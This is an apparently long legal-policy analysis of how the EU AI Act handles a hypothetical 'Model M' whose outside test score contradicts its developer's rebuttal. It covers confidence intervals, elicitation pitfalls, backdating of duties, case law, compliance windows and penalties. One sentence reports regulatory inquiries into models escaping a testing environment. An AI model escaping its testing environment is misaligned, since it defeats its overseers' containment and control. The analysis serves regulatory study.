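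The required strength of evidence is less clear. In a 2023 merger case, *Commission v CK Telecoms*, the Court held that the Commission can block a merger if harm to competition is more likely than not. If the same standard applied to designations, a score could be sufficient without being statistically significant. In cases about fines, EU courts give the company the benefit of the doubt, so the same test result might justify putting M in the stricter class without justifying a fine.

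### When 55% is a false alarm

Suppose the outsiders gave M 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, and it solved 55. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved the score, runs from about 45% to 65%. This rules out the original 22%, but M's true success rate could still be below the 50% that the leading models had scored on day 0. The table shows how this uncertainty changes with the number of tasks. The last column is calculated as if every success rate were equally likely before the test and the 50% were exact.

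| Tasks | Solved | 95% confidence interval | Chance that M's true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 40% to 70% | 73% |
| 100 | 55 | 45% to 65% | 84% |
| 400 | 220 | 50% to 60% | 98% |

All three results would satisfy a "more likely than not" standard, even the one from 40 tasks. A regulator that wanted the whole interval to be above 50% would need about 380 tasks. With 100 tasks, the outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof, because a developer that had to prove M was below 50% would fail, and so would a regulator that had to show with 95% confidence that M was above it. The leading models' score also has a margin of error. If it too came from 100 tasks, the measured gap would still be five points, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from 9 points in the leaders' favour to 19 in M's.

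The alarm could be false because of how the outsiders counted successes. If they gave M three attempts at each task, and all the tasks were equally hard for it, a score of 55% would imply a success rate of about 23% per attempt. A regulator that repeated the test with three attempts would get about 55% and confirm the outsiders' result. If it allowed one attempt, it would get about 23% and confirm the developer's result. Both replications would be sound, and M would be behind the leading models in either case, provided that those models got the same number of attempts as M.

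Choosing the best of several complete runs causes a different problem, because the best score may be high only by luck. Suppose M's true success rate is 45% on every task, and the outsiders try 20 prompts that make no real difference. Each run of 100 tasks has about a 3% chance of reaching 55% by luck, but there is more than a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 runs will. If the outsiders publish only the best run, readers will think they have found a better prompt. The regulator can expose the mistake by running the winning prompt on 400 new tasks. If M solves 180 of them, or 45%, the interval would run from 40% to just under 50%, which would put M below the leaders' recorded score.

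Trying many prompts is still a legitimate part of elicitation, and an attacker would do the same. The outsiders' mistake was using the same run to choose a prompt and to measure how well it worked. They could have chosen the prompt on practice tasks and then reported its score on new ones. A regulator could probably afford the computing, since 400 tasks would cost about $4,000 at AISI's average of about $10 a run. Writing 400 good tasks that M cannot have seen is probably harder.

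The law does not specify which of these checks the regulator must make. The Code (Samwald et al.) lists several signs of a rigorous evaluation, namely large enough samples, statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions and reproduction by independent third parties, but those standards apply to signatories' tests of systemic-risk models. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a sample size, a confidence level or a number of attempts for the Commission's own tests, or specifies whether the Commission must retest the leading models under the same conditions.

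Articles 91 and 92 also give the Commission powers over providers, not over outside researchers. If the researchers who got 55% from M refuse to share their prompts, software and transcripts, the Commission has to build its own version of their test. If M then scores 30%, the Commission will not know whether the researchers were wrong or were better at eliciting M's capabilities.

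## From what date the stricter status applies

Once the Commission has confirmed a contradicting result, it must decide when the developer's stricter duties began, and therefore whether the developer is already in breach. The Commission's guidelines give a starting date for every route into the systemic-risk class except the one that fits Model M, where the Commission accepts a rebuttal and later changes its mind.

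### The date for each route

When the European Commission rejects a rebuttal, it confirms a status that the model already had. Under the Commission's guidelines, the stricter duties run from the moment the model first had high-impact capabilities. In its published answers on the guidelines, the Commission gives a more practical date, when the model meets the compute threshold. Training M took twice the threshold amount of compute, so if training ran at a steady pace from 150 to 60 days before release, M reached the threshold halfway through, on day −105. A developer that put off its risk assessment while waiting for a decision on its rebuttal, and was rejected on day 0, would already be 105 days late. The duties can apply this early because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run.

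A rejection therefore applies retroactively, while an acceptance ends the provider's duties only from the day the provider learns of the decision. M's developer had the duties from day −105 to day 0, even though the Commission then agreed that M did not belong in the class.

When the stricter duties begin depends on the legal basis for the designation. Under Article 52(4), which covers models equivalent to the most advanced ones, they begin when the Commission informs the provider. Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model first had high-impact capabilities, so not notifying the Commission does not delay them.

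A developer under the compute threshold would expect the later date, since the guidelines do not require it to notify. But Article 52(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to establish that. Suppose M had been trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer had privately measured 55% before release. A court that read the article literally could find that the developer should have notified the Commission within two weeks, in which case the stricter status would be backdated. The developer could reply that it relied on the Commission's guidelines, but these do not bind the Court of Justice.

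### When the Commission reverses an acceptance

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again ("renotify") if the facts change or the original information proves deficient. If the Commission then reverses the acceptance, the guidelines do not specify the date from which the rejection applies.

They contain no deadline for renotifying either. If the two-week deadline for an ordinary notification applied by analogy, M's developer would have until day 284, two weeks after the outsiders published their claim on day 270. But the duty arises when a defect in the information "becomes known", and the developer could object that an unverified claim did not make a defect known.

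The guidelines' wording supports two possible starting dates when the Commission reverses its acceptance of a rebuttal. The model then "becomes" a systemic-risk model, whereas a model whose rebuttal is rejected at the outset is "confirmed" to be one. The word "becomes" suggests a new status that begins with the reversal. But the reversal results in a rejection decision, and the guidelines backdate rejections with no exception for late ones.

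The reason for the reversal may matter more than the choice of verb. If the developer had trained M further on day 100 and raised its score to 60%, the facts would have changed that day, and the stricter status could not sensibly begin earlier. The facts can also change after an acceptance based on a forecast, since a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete and the finished model may score higher than forecast. M's weights, however, were the same on day 0 and day 270, so if the acceptance was wrong, it was wrong from the day the Commission made it.

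The table applies each route to M. Every row except the first assumes that the Commission decides on day 344, the earliest likely date once the developer has had its hearing. The last column shows how long the developer could have gone without meeting its duties by the time of the decision.

| Route | What happens | Duties begin | Possible days of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected rebuttal | The Commission rejects the arguments on day 0 | Day −105 | 105 |
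| Failure to notify | The developer never notifies, and the Commission designates M under Article 52(1) | Day −105 | 449 |
| Designation under Article 52(4) | The acceptance stands, and the Commission designates M as equivalent | Day 344 | 0 |
| Reversed acceptance, backdated fully | The Commission treats the acceptance as if it had never existed | Day 0, since the duties already applied before then | 344 |
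| Reversed acceptance, backdated to publication | The Commission counts from the outsiders' result | Day 270 | 74 |
| Reversed acceptance, not backdated | The Commission counts from its own decision | Day 344 | 0 |

The Commission may be able to choose between reversing its acceptance and designating M, because under the guidelines an acceptance does not prevent a later designation under Article 52(4). Designation would avoid a dispute over backdating, but the Commission would have to show that M is equivalent to the leading models. In a reversal, it could rely on the compute presumption instead.

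### Arguments for each date

The main argument for day 0 is that the Act ties the status to what a model can do, not to when someone measures it. A competitor that properly tested an equally capable model would have borne the cost of the stricter duties from the start. If the status applied to M only from a later date, its developer would have saved that cost because its test was worse.

However, a developer cannot go back and assess the risks of a release that has already happened, or protect model weights from past thefts. Of the four Article 55 duties, the only one it can meaningfully perform late is reporting serious incidents, which it can find by searching its records. Backdating would therefore do little directly for safety. It would mainly expose the developer to fines, as far as the limitation period allows, and perhaps strengthen claims for damages.

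Day 270 is a compromise. The developer knew from then on that its 22% might be wrong, and starting the duties then instead of on day 344 removes the incentive to delay them by disputing the result. But on day 270 the 55% was an outside claim, which could have come from leaked test questions or a lucky run. If any published score could start the duties, developers would have to act on false alarms too.

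By day 330 the Commission has confirmed the result, which addresses the concern about false alarms, but the confirmation is an internal finding that the developer may not have seen. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to a company takes effect when the institution notifies the company, which favours day 344 as the date the stricter status begins.

### EU law on withdrawing a favourable decision

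The EU courts have developed rules on when institutions can withdraw decisions that benefited someone, and these rules treat lawful and unlawful decisions differently. In *Verli-Wallace v Commission* (1983), the Court of Justice held that an institution cannot retroactively withdraw a lawful decision that gave someone individual rights. It can at most end the decision's effect for the future.

The rule for withdrawing unlawful decisions comes from *Alpha Steel v Commission* (1982). The Commission had replaced a steelmaker's production quota while the company was challenging it in court. The Court allowed the withdrawal, provided the Commission acted within a reasonable time and considered how far the company might have relied on the first decision being lawful. The steelmaker could hardly claim to have relied much on a quota it was challenging, but M's developer asked for its decision and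 released a product because of it.

*De Compte v Parliament* (1997) is closer to M. The European Parliament recognised that one of its officials had an occupational disease, then withdrew the recognition retroactively about three months later because it considered it a legal mistake. The Court ruled for the official because he could rely on the decision once Parliament notified him of it, he had not obtained it through false or incomplete information, and no public interest outweighed his interest in keeping it. The Court assumed that the recognition was unlawful, so someone can rely on *de Compte* even when the original decision was wrong.

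Whether M's acceptance was unlawful depends on why the later score was higher. EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the time, and complex technical assessments on the information then available to the institution. If the outsiders used a technique invented on day 200, the Commission may have decided correctly on day 0 given what anyone could have known then. The acceptance would then be lawful, and the Commission could withdraw it only for the future. If a competent tester could have got 55% on day 0, the case for calling the acceptance unlawful is stronger.

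The time limit is less of an obstacle. In *Consorzio Cooperative d'Abruzzo v Commission* (1987), the Court considered a delay of more than two years too long for withdrawing a grant of agricultural aid. The 344 days in M's case are well short of that, and the Commission would stress that it acted 74 days after the outsiders published.

The hardest issue is whether the developer supplied incomplete information. If it had measured 50% internally but filed only the 22%, it would lose the protection of *de Compte*, and the Commission could backdate the reversal to day 0. If it tested honestly but not very thoroughly, the answer is less clear. The guidelines call for information "available" to the provider at the time of notification, and a score that nobody had measured was not available. But the Commission can regard a low score as substantially incomplete if the developer did not disclose that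 it had used a small token budget and a single attempt.

The Commission could also argue that the developer had been warned. EU courts protect only expectations that rest on precise and unconditional assurances, and the acceptance came with a duty to renotify. This argument is stronger for ending the exemption for the future than for removing it retroactively. The developer could infer from the duty to renotify that its exemption might end, but not that the Commission might later treat the exempt period as a breach.

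Public safety matters more than the sums at stake in *de Compte*, but a status that starts on day 344 protects the public from that day on. Backdating it can affect safety only by influencing how other developers test.

A court applying these cases would probably start the stricter status on the date of the decision if the developer had been open about its testing, and on day 0 if it had withheld or misrepresented results. If the developer knew of the 55% and failed to renotify, the court might choose a date in between, such as day 284. No EU court has yet ruled on such a case.

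### US law on backdated decisions

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue, so a new test score does not change a developer's class. If Congress or a state adopted a capability threshold, courts would probably start from three cases about retroactivity and fair notice.

In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. The federal health department had reissued a rule on Medicare payments, applied it to earlier years, and sought more than $2 million back from seven hospitals. If an AI agency lowered its threshold from 60% to 50% by a new rule, it would need the same express power to put M in the stricter class for past months.

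*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) applied a similar presumption to statutes. An employee sought damages for sexual harassment under a law that Congress had passed while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court refused to apply it to the earlier conduct. The Court treats a law as retroactive if it takes away rights that someone had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or adds new duties to completed transactions. A backdated status would at least increase the liability of M's developer for past conduct, by making nine months of ordinary business a breach.

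An agency could answer that it was applying an old rule to newly discovered facts. When a tax authority finds undeclared income, it taxes that income for the year in which the taxpayer earned it, and nobody calls that retroactive law. US agencies also have more freedom to act retroactively when they decide individual cases than when they make rules. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court accepted that a new principle adopted in a single case can have retroactive effects, and weighed those effects against the harm of not applying the statute properly. The agency's answer is strong if the law always had a clear test that M would have failed. It is weaker if the agency had to work out after release how many attempts, which tools and how many tokens count.

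Even when an agency interprets a rule correctly, it may be unable to punish someone who could not have known that interpretation. General Electric drained toxic PCBs from old electrical transformers, rinsed the transformers with a solvent and distilled the used solvent for reuse. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that its rules did not allow the distillation and fined the company $25,000. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation but threw out the fine, because the company could not have identified that interpretation with enough certainty from the rules and the agency's public statements.

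Under the same approach, the agency could treat M as above the threshold from day 0 and, for example, require the developer to report old incidents. It could do this without fining the developer for the period when the developer had no fair notice. The developer would have a good argument that it had no fair notice if the agency, like the Commission, had set no elicitation standard for rebuttals.

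Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider US rules that would require a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. They regard the constitutional concerns about fair procedure as negligible, but advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A legislator could also define when it ends. Most of the dispute over M would be settled if each acceptance decision stated the date from which a reversal would apply.

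### A threshold that keeps rising

The level that M has to reach rises with the leading models' scores, so the date of the comparison matters as well as the starting date. If those models still score 80% on day 344, as they did on day 270, the outcome for M's 55% depends on both dates.

| | Compared with the leaders on day 0 (50%) | Compared with the leaders on day 344 (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Status backdated to day 0 | In the class, with 344 days of missed duties | Not in the class |
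| Status from the decision | In the class from day 344, although 25 points behind | Not in the class |

For the original rebuttal, the guidelines point to a comparison around day 0, the time of notification. But when the developer renotifies on, say, day 284, that is a new notification, and the developer can argue that although the 22% was wrong, M is still not among the leaders. The Commission could reply that it is correcting its first decision, so it should use the first comparison.

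A third approach is to compare M with the leaders continuously. If their score rose in a straight line from 50% to 80% over 270 days, it passed 55% on day 45. M would have been in the stricter class for its first 45 days and out of it ever since. In practice, the leaders' score would jump with each new release, so M might have left the class in a single day. Either way, a developer benefits if the error is discovered later. If outsiders had published on day 30, when the leaders would have scored about 53%, M would still have matched them. By day 60 the leaders would have scored about 57%, and M would no longer have matched them.

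Continuous comparison fits the definition well, but not the rest of the Act. The only procedure in Article 52 for removing a model from the class because others have overtaken it is reassessment after a designation under Article 52(4). M also remains above 10^25 FLOP, so the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, however old it is. Its developer would have to rebut that presumption again.

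One argument for keeping M in the class is that its abilities have not shrunk. If it could help someone attack a power plant on day 0, it can still do so on day 344. The argument against is that the systemic-risk class is for frontier models, whose risks nobody yet knows well, and that M adds little danger once much stronger models are available. That is less convincing if the stronger models have safeguards and M's weights are free to download.

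The Commission has another way to designate a model that has fallen behind, because Article 52(4) covers equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria, presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If M had reached that number in its first 344 days, the Commission could designate it on that basis without deciding which leading models to compare it with.

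A more precise definition would also help. The Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC, coordinated experts who worked on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). The Commission can write benchmarks into law through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026.

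Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local companies. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP on day 300, M would no longer meet the presumption on day 344. The Commission would need other evidence to put M in the class from that date, but the old threshold could still matter for the months before day 300.

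### Contesting a designation

A provider must wait six months after a designation under Article 52(4) before asking the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision. The Commission must consider the request and "may" decide to reassess, so the provider has no right to a new evaluation. If the Commission reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Providers file these requests through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

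If the Commission designated M on day 344, the developer could file its first request around day 527. It could cite further progress by the leading models as a new reason. If their scores had risen from 80% to 90%, M would be 35 points behind instead of 25. A complaint that the Commission's test on day 330 used leaked questions would qualify less easily, because that flaw existed before the designation, even if the developer discovered it later.

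A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to challenge it in the EU's General Court. It has two months from the Commission's notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance, so M's developer has until about day 415. This is more than three months before it can request a reassessment. If it waits for the reassessment, it loses the chance to challenge the original decision directly. The duties still apply during the case unless the court suspends them with an interim order.

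Article 52(5) allows a provider to request reassessment after six months, but only if its model was designated under Article 52(4). A provider that failed to notify, or whose acceptance the Commission reversed, has no express right to do so. M's developer therefore has reason to prefer designation under Article 52(4) to a reversal, because it would have no backdated duties and a defined way to leave the class. It could still challenge a reversal in the General Court, within the same time limit.

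### Practice up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating a model or reversing an accepted rebuttal. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so outsiders should in principle be able to see when a model enters the class. But the list would show when each provider's duties began only if the Commission included those dates.

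The enforcement made public so far concerns other matters. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, where the open legal question was whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The AI Office's first information requests did touch on classification indirectly, and Mätzler infers from them that the office expects providers to have checked whether their own models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A provider that has done so and kept a dated record could more easily show what it knew on day 0.

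The guidelines also appear unchanged. A client update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the rules of the original version. In spring 2026 the European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed only the text of 18 July 2025, so the law firm's dates are probably mistakes. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines as technology and the market develop, and could add the missing date then.

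## How long a developer has to comply after reclassification

The EU's AI Act has no general compliance window between a model's reclassification and the start of its developer's new duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must comply from the moment its model enters the systemic-risk class. If the Commission designates Model M on day 344, M's developer is required to carry out a state-of-the-art evaluation from that day.

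No developer could meet that deadline. Suppose M's developer starts work on day 330, when the Commission tells it that the outsiders' result has held up. It needs 10 business days to prepare, 20 to run the tests, and 15 to write up the results and get them approved. The work takes nine weeks, so the developer finishes on day 393, after 49 days in breach.

The rule makes more sense for developers that cross the compute threshold, because they can anticipate the stricter duties and prepare while the model is still in training. A developer whose model is reclassified because later testing contradicts an earlier result gets much less warning.

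The Commission can choose to give developers time to comply. In its guidelines, it promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to supervision. It also invites providers that were training models around August 2025 to tell the AI Office how and when they will comply, and promises particular consideration for those that had not released a systemic-risk model before. M's developer could ask for similar treatment, but it would have no deadline it could rely on in court.

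### Models from before August 2025

Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not specify whether this deadline applies to an old model that the Commission designates today, but the wording of the article suggests that it does. The only condition is when the model reached the market, and the deadline applies to the provider's obligations under the Act in general. On this reading, if the Commission designated a model from early 2025 on 5 December 2026, its provider would have 240 days to comply.

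The Commission could reply that Article 111(3) exists to help providers adapt to a new law, not to a new status under that law. It could also point out that providers must "take the necessary steps" to comply by the deadline, which suggests that they should start working towards compliance before then. That wording might justify asking providers for a plan, but neither argument changes the date in the text.

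The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to an old model throughout its lifecycle, which includes later training by the same provider. A provider that fine-tuned an early-2025 model in 2026 and doubled its score could therefore still use that deadline. However, providers designated later would have less time to comply, with only one day left on 1 August 2027 and none a week later.

M's developer cannot use this rule because M reached the market too late. The Commission accepted the developer's rebuttal on the day of M's release, and it could take such decisions only from 2 August 2025.

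Under the guidelines, providers of older models also need not retrain a model or make it unlearn material where this is impossible for past actions, or where information about the training data is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. They must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training-data summary. This exception does not help with the Article 55 duties, because a provider can evaluate an old model or protect its weights without knowing what was in the training data.

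In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that revised neighbouring rules but left Article 111(3) unchanged (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amendments gave providers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. They also let the AI Office set a "reasonable period" for compliance when it finds that certain AI systems break the rules.

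### Windows in other laws

Four other laws set a period for a product or service that moves into a stricter class.

| Law | Event | Applies sooner | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission designates a very large platform or search engine | Annual supervisory fee | 4 months after notification |
| EU Digital Markets Act | The Commission designates a "gatekeeper" | Duty to report planned mergers | 6 months after designation |
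| EU Medical Device Regulation | A device moves out of the lowest class | Incident reporting and monitoring of devices in use | 31 December 2028, on conditions |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | An older type of device moves into class III, the highest | Incident reporting, as before | About 30 months to apply for approval |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a provider must finish its first risk assessment within four months of designation and publish its first transparency report two months after that. If the service stays under 45 million users for a year, the Commission ends the designation and the extra duties stop four months later.

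The online marketplace Temu had about four months to comply with the extra duties that came with its designation. The Commission designated it on 31 May 2024, and the duties applied from 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission decision designating Temu as a Very Large Online Platform*. The European Commission's list of designated services shows that the Commission sent Temu a first request for information on 28 June, before the duties applied, and opened formal proceedings on 31 October, a month after they took effect.

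The Commission found Temu's 2024 risk assessment too general. It relied on information about online shopping as a whole and badly underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In test purchases, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that it concerned the company's first assessment, not its current systems.

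Temu did not produce a satisfactory assessment within the four-month window, and the Commission accepted its plan for fixing the problem only on 26 October 2026, almost 29 months after designation. M's developer could make the same mistake by filing a general discussion of AI risk when the Commission wants evidence about M.

The Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that this was a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the compliance deadline at the end of December, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives it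 as "by January 2027". On either date, OpenAI was still within its compliance period in early December.

ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI, among other things, to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI had plenty of warning, since Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had explored ways for the Commission to designate ChatGPT three years earlier. The designation depends on the number of users, so it does not affect whether ChatGPT's models are in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

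The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, can treat rivals and business customers. The first six gatekeepers had six months to adapt their services and file a compliance report, Verdict reported. Booking, the travel company, became a gatekeeper on 13 May 2024, and its duties began on 14 November, according to a report published by EU Monitor. Before those duties began, it changed its contracts so that, from 1 July, hotels in the European Economic Area no longer had to give it prices at least as good as those they offered elsewhere.

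On the day it designated Booking, the Commission also accepted a rebuttal from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. TikTok's advertising service had passed the DMA's size thresholds, but ByteDance showed that it was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers. If the Commission later designated the service, ByteDance would have six months to comply, counted from the decision that lists the service. M's developer would be in much the same position under the AI Act, but would not get the six months.

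Makers of reclassified medical devices got far longer to comply. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 moved many products into higher classes, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose patients or choose treatments. Makers of devices in class I, the lowest, had mostly certified their own products, but after the change many needed approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The original text gave these makers no extra time beyond the Regulation's general start date, a gap similar to the one in the AI Act. Lawmakers corrected this in December 2019 by giving them until May 2024.

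There were too few notified bodies to certify the devices in time, so a 2023 amendment moved the deadline to the end of 2028. To stop makers from simply waiting, it gave the extension only to those that applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. The extension did not cover devices whose design had changed significantly or that presented an unacceptable risk. The new rules on incident reporting had already applied to these devices since May 2021, although most makers did not need a certificate until much later.

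On 5 January 2016, after reports of serious complications, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina into class III, its highest risk class. It gave makers until 5 July 2018 to apply for approval. Boston Scientific and Coloplast applied, and kept selling their mesh while the FDA reviewed the evidence. On 16 April 2019, more than three years after the reclassification, the FDA ordered them to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

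### What a window for AI models should contain

A flat window gives the developer the same deadline for every duty. It is easy to understand and lets the developer plan its own work. But it has to be long enough for the slowest duty, so the developer can also put off the quick ones. If M's developer had six months from its designation on day 344, the window would end and its duties would begin on day 527, about when it could first request a reassessment to leave the class.

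Lawmakers can set a separate deadline for each duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital components, does this. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Most of its other requirements apply only from December 2027. A company can report a security flaw long before it has redesigned its product.

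The Article 55 duties also differ in how long they take to meet. A developer can start reporting serious incidents within days, since this requires people and a procedure but no new technology. The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report the most urgent incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Some protections against theft and misuse are also quick to put in place, such as limiting how much each customer uses the model, checking the identity of customers who want its riskiest functions, and reducing the number of employees who can copy the weights.

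A full evaluation takes weeks even when nothing goes wrong. Security upgrades can take months if the developer has to buy hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs and then have outsiders try to break in. The quick measures serve as safeguards until that work is finished. If the evaluation shows that they are stricter than M needs, the developer can then relax them.

Some developers will need more time for reasons they cannot control. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that the supply of outside evaluators is still developing, so M's developer might not find one for several weeks. An extension is reasonable if the developer can show that it tried to find one and the interim safeguards stay in place. The device rules suggest that the developer should also have booked an evaluator by an early date. Without this condition, the developers that waited longest would have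 the best case for an extension.

A shorter window for developers at fault would be hard to apply, because the regulator may need months to find out whether M's 22% came from careless testing, and the window could be over by then. Testing also takes as long for a careless developer as for a careful one, so giving the careless one only 30 days would probably produce an assessment as thin as Temu's. It would be better to deny a developer at fault any extensions, impose tighter interim limits on it, and use fines as the punishment.

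### A staged schedule for M

The schedule below starts on day 330 and ends six months later.

| Deadline | What M's developer must have done |
|---|---|
| Day 332 | Put staff on call to report incidents, and stopped deleting logs |
| Day 337 | Limited customers' use of M's riskiest functions and employees' access to the weights |
| Day 358 | Searched its records for incidents since day 0 and written a safety framework |
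| Day 420 | Completed the evaluation and adjusted its safeguards to the results |
| Day 513 | Finished the security upgrades and had outsiders test them |

The third deadline allows four weeks, the time the Code gives signatories to finish their framework after notifying the Commission. The fourth leaves 27 days after the nine weeks of evaluation. The first two are harder to impose because they fall before the Commission can designate M on day 344. A law based on this schedule would need to make them binding during the developer's hearing, or they would be delayed by two weeks.

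This schedule and a flat window can be compared by the exposure they allow, where one unit is a day on which people can misuse M through the developer's service with no extra safeguards. If, for example, the limits from day 337 block 60% of misuse and the adjusted safeguards from day 420 block 80%, M would have 7 days at full exposure, 83 at 40% and 93 at 20%, or about 59 units in total. Under a flat six-month window, a developer that waited until the last day would allow 183 units.

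These percentages are guesses, so the table also shows a case with much weaker safeguards, which block 20% and then 40%. In both cases, the developer does everything as late as the law allows, and safeguards under a flat window work as well as the adjusted ones once the window ends.

| Schedule from day 330 | Exposure with strong safeguards | Exposure with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 6 months | 183 | 183 |
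| Flat, 4 months | 134 | 159 |
| Staged, 6 months | 59 | 129 |

The staged schedule leaves less exposure than the flat four-month window in both cases, even though it gives the developer two more months to finish. With strong safeguards, a flat window would have to be only 28 days to match it, which is less than half the time the evaluation takes. Staging also lets the regulator act sooner, because it could find a missed deadline on day 332, whereas under the flat six-month window the developer could not be late until day 513.

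However, M had been on the market for 330 days before any of these schedules began. Total exposure from day 0 is 513 units with the flat six-month window and about 389 with the staged schedule and strong safeguards, a reduction of 24%. Finding the error 124 days earlier would have reduced exposure by the same amount, even with the flat window.

The comparison also assumes that people can use M only through the developer's service. If they can download the weights, limits on the service will not stop anyone who runs a copy elsewhere. All three schedules would then leave 183 units of exposure, and the copies would still be in use after day 513.

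## Penalties for inadequate or misrepresented testing

Whether anyone can punish M's developer depends on how it arrived at the 22% it reported. The developer may have tested carefully and missed the capability, given a false account of the results, or done something in between.

| How the 22% came about | EU AI Act | California and New York, if M were above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Careful test that missed the capability | No fine | No penalty |
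| Careless test | Fine possible, if the developer had a duty to test | Penalty possible, if the developer broke its own framework or made unreasonable claims |
| Deliberately avoided test | Fine possible, if the developer had a duty to test, and probably a higher one | Penalty possible, and the developer cannot plead good faith |
| False account of the results | Fine possible for misleading information | Penalty possible for a false statement |

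### Fault under the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. This applies to every ground for a fine, including breaching the Act's duties, ignoring a request for information, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model. A developer that tested carefully therefore faces no fine for an incorrect test result, but it must still meet the stricter duties once the Commission reclassifies the model.

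The AI Act does not define negligence, but the Court of Justice has interpreted a similar condition in EU data protection law, which also limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million over old tenant records. In its 2023 judgment, the Court held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. The regulator does not have to show that managers knew. If the Court interpreted Article 101 in the same way, M's developer could be liable because an engineer capped the token budget to save time, even if no director knew about it.

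A developer can be punished for a careless test only if it had a duty to test well. M's developer had that duty from day −105 to day 0, so the Commission could fine it for a careless test during that period, even if M's new status starts only on day 344.

A developer that trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have had no duty to test it well, at least on the Commission's reading of the Act. It could have run the same careless test, or no test, without risking a fine. Article 53 requires most providers of ordinary models to document their testing and its results, but it doesn't require the testing to be adequate.

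The EU AI Act has no separate offence of avoiding a test. The Commission would have to treat avoidance as an intentional breach of the duty to evaluate the model. Intent is hard to prove because a careless developer and an evasive one can report the same low score.

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, US courts can treat a party that deliberately avoided learning a fact as if it knew that fact. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the manufacturer knew of the patent, because the company had believed there was a high probability that one existed and had taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

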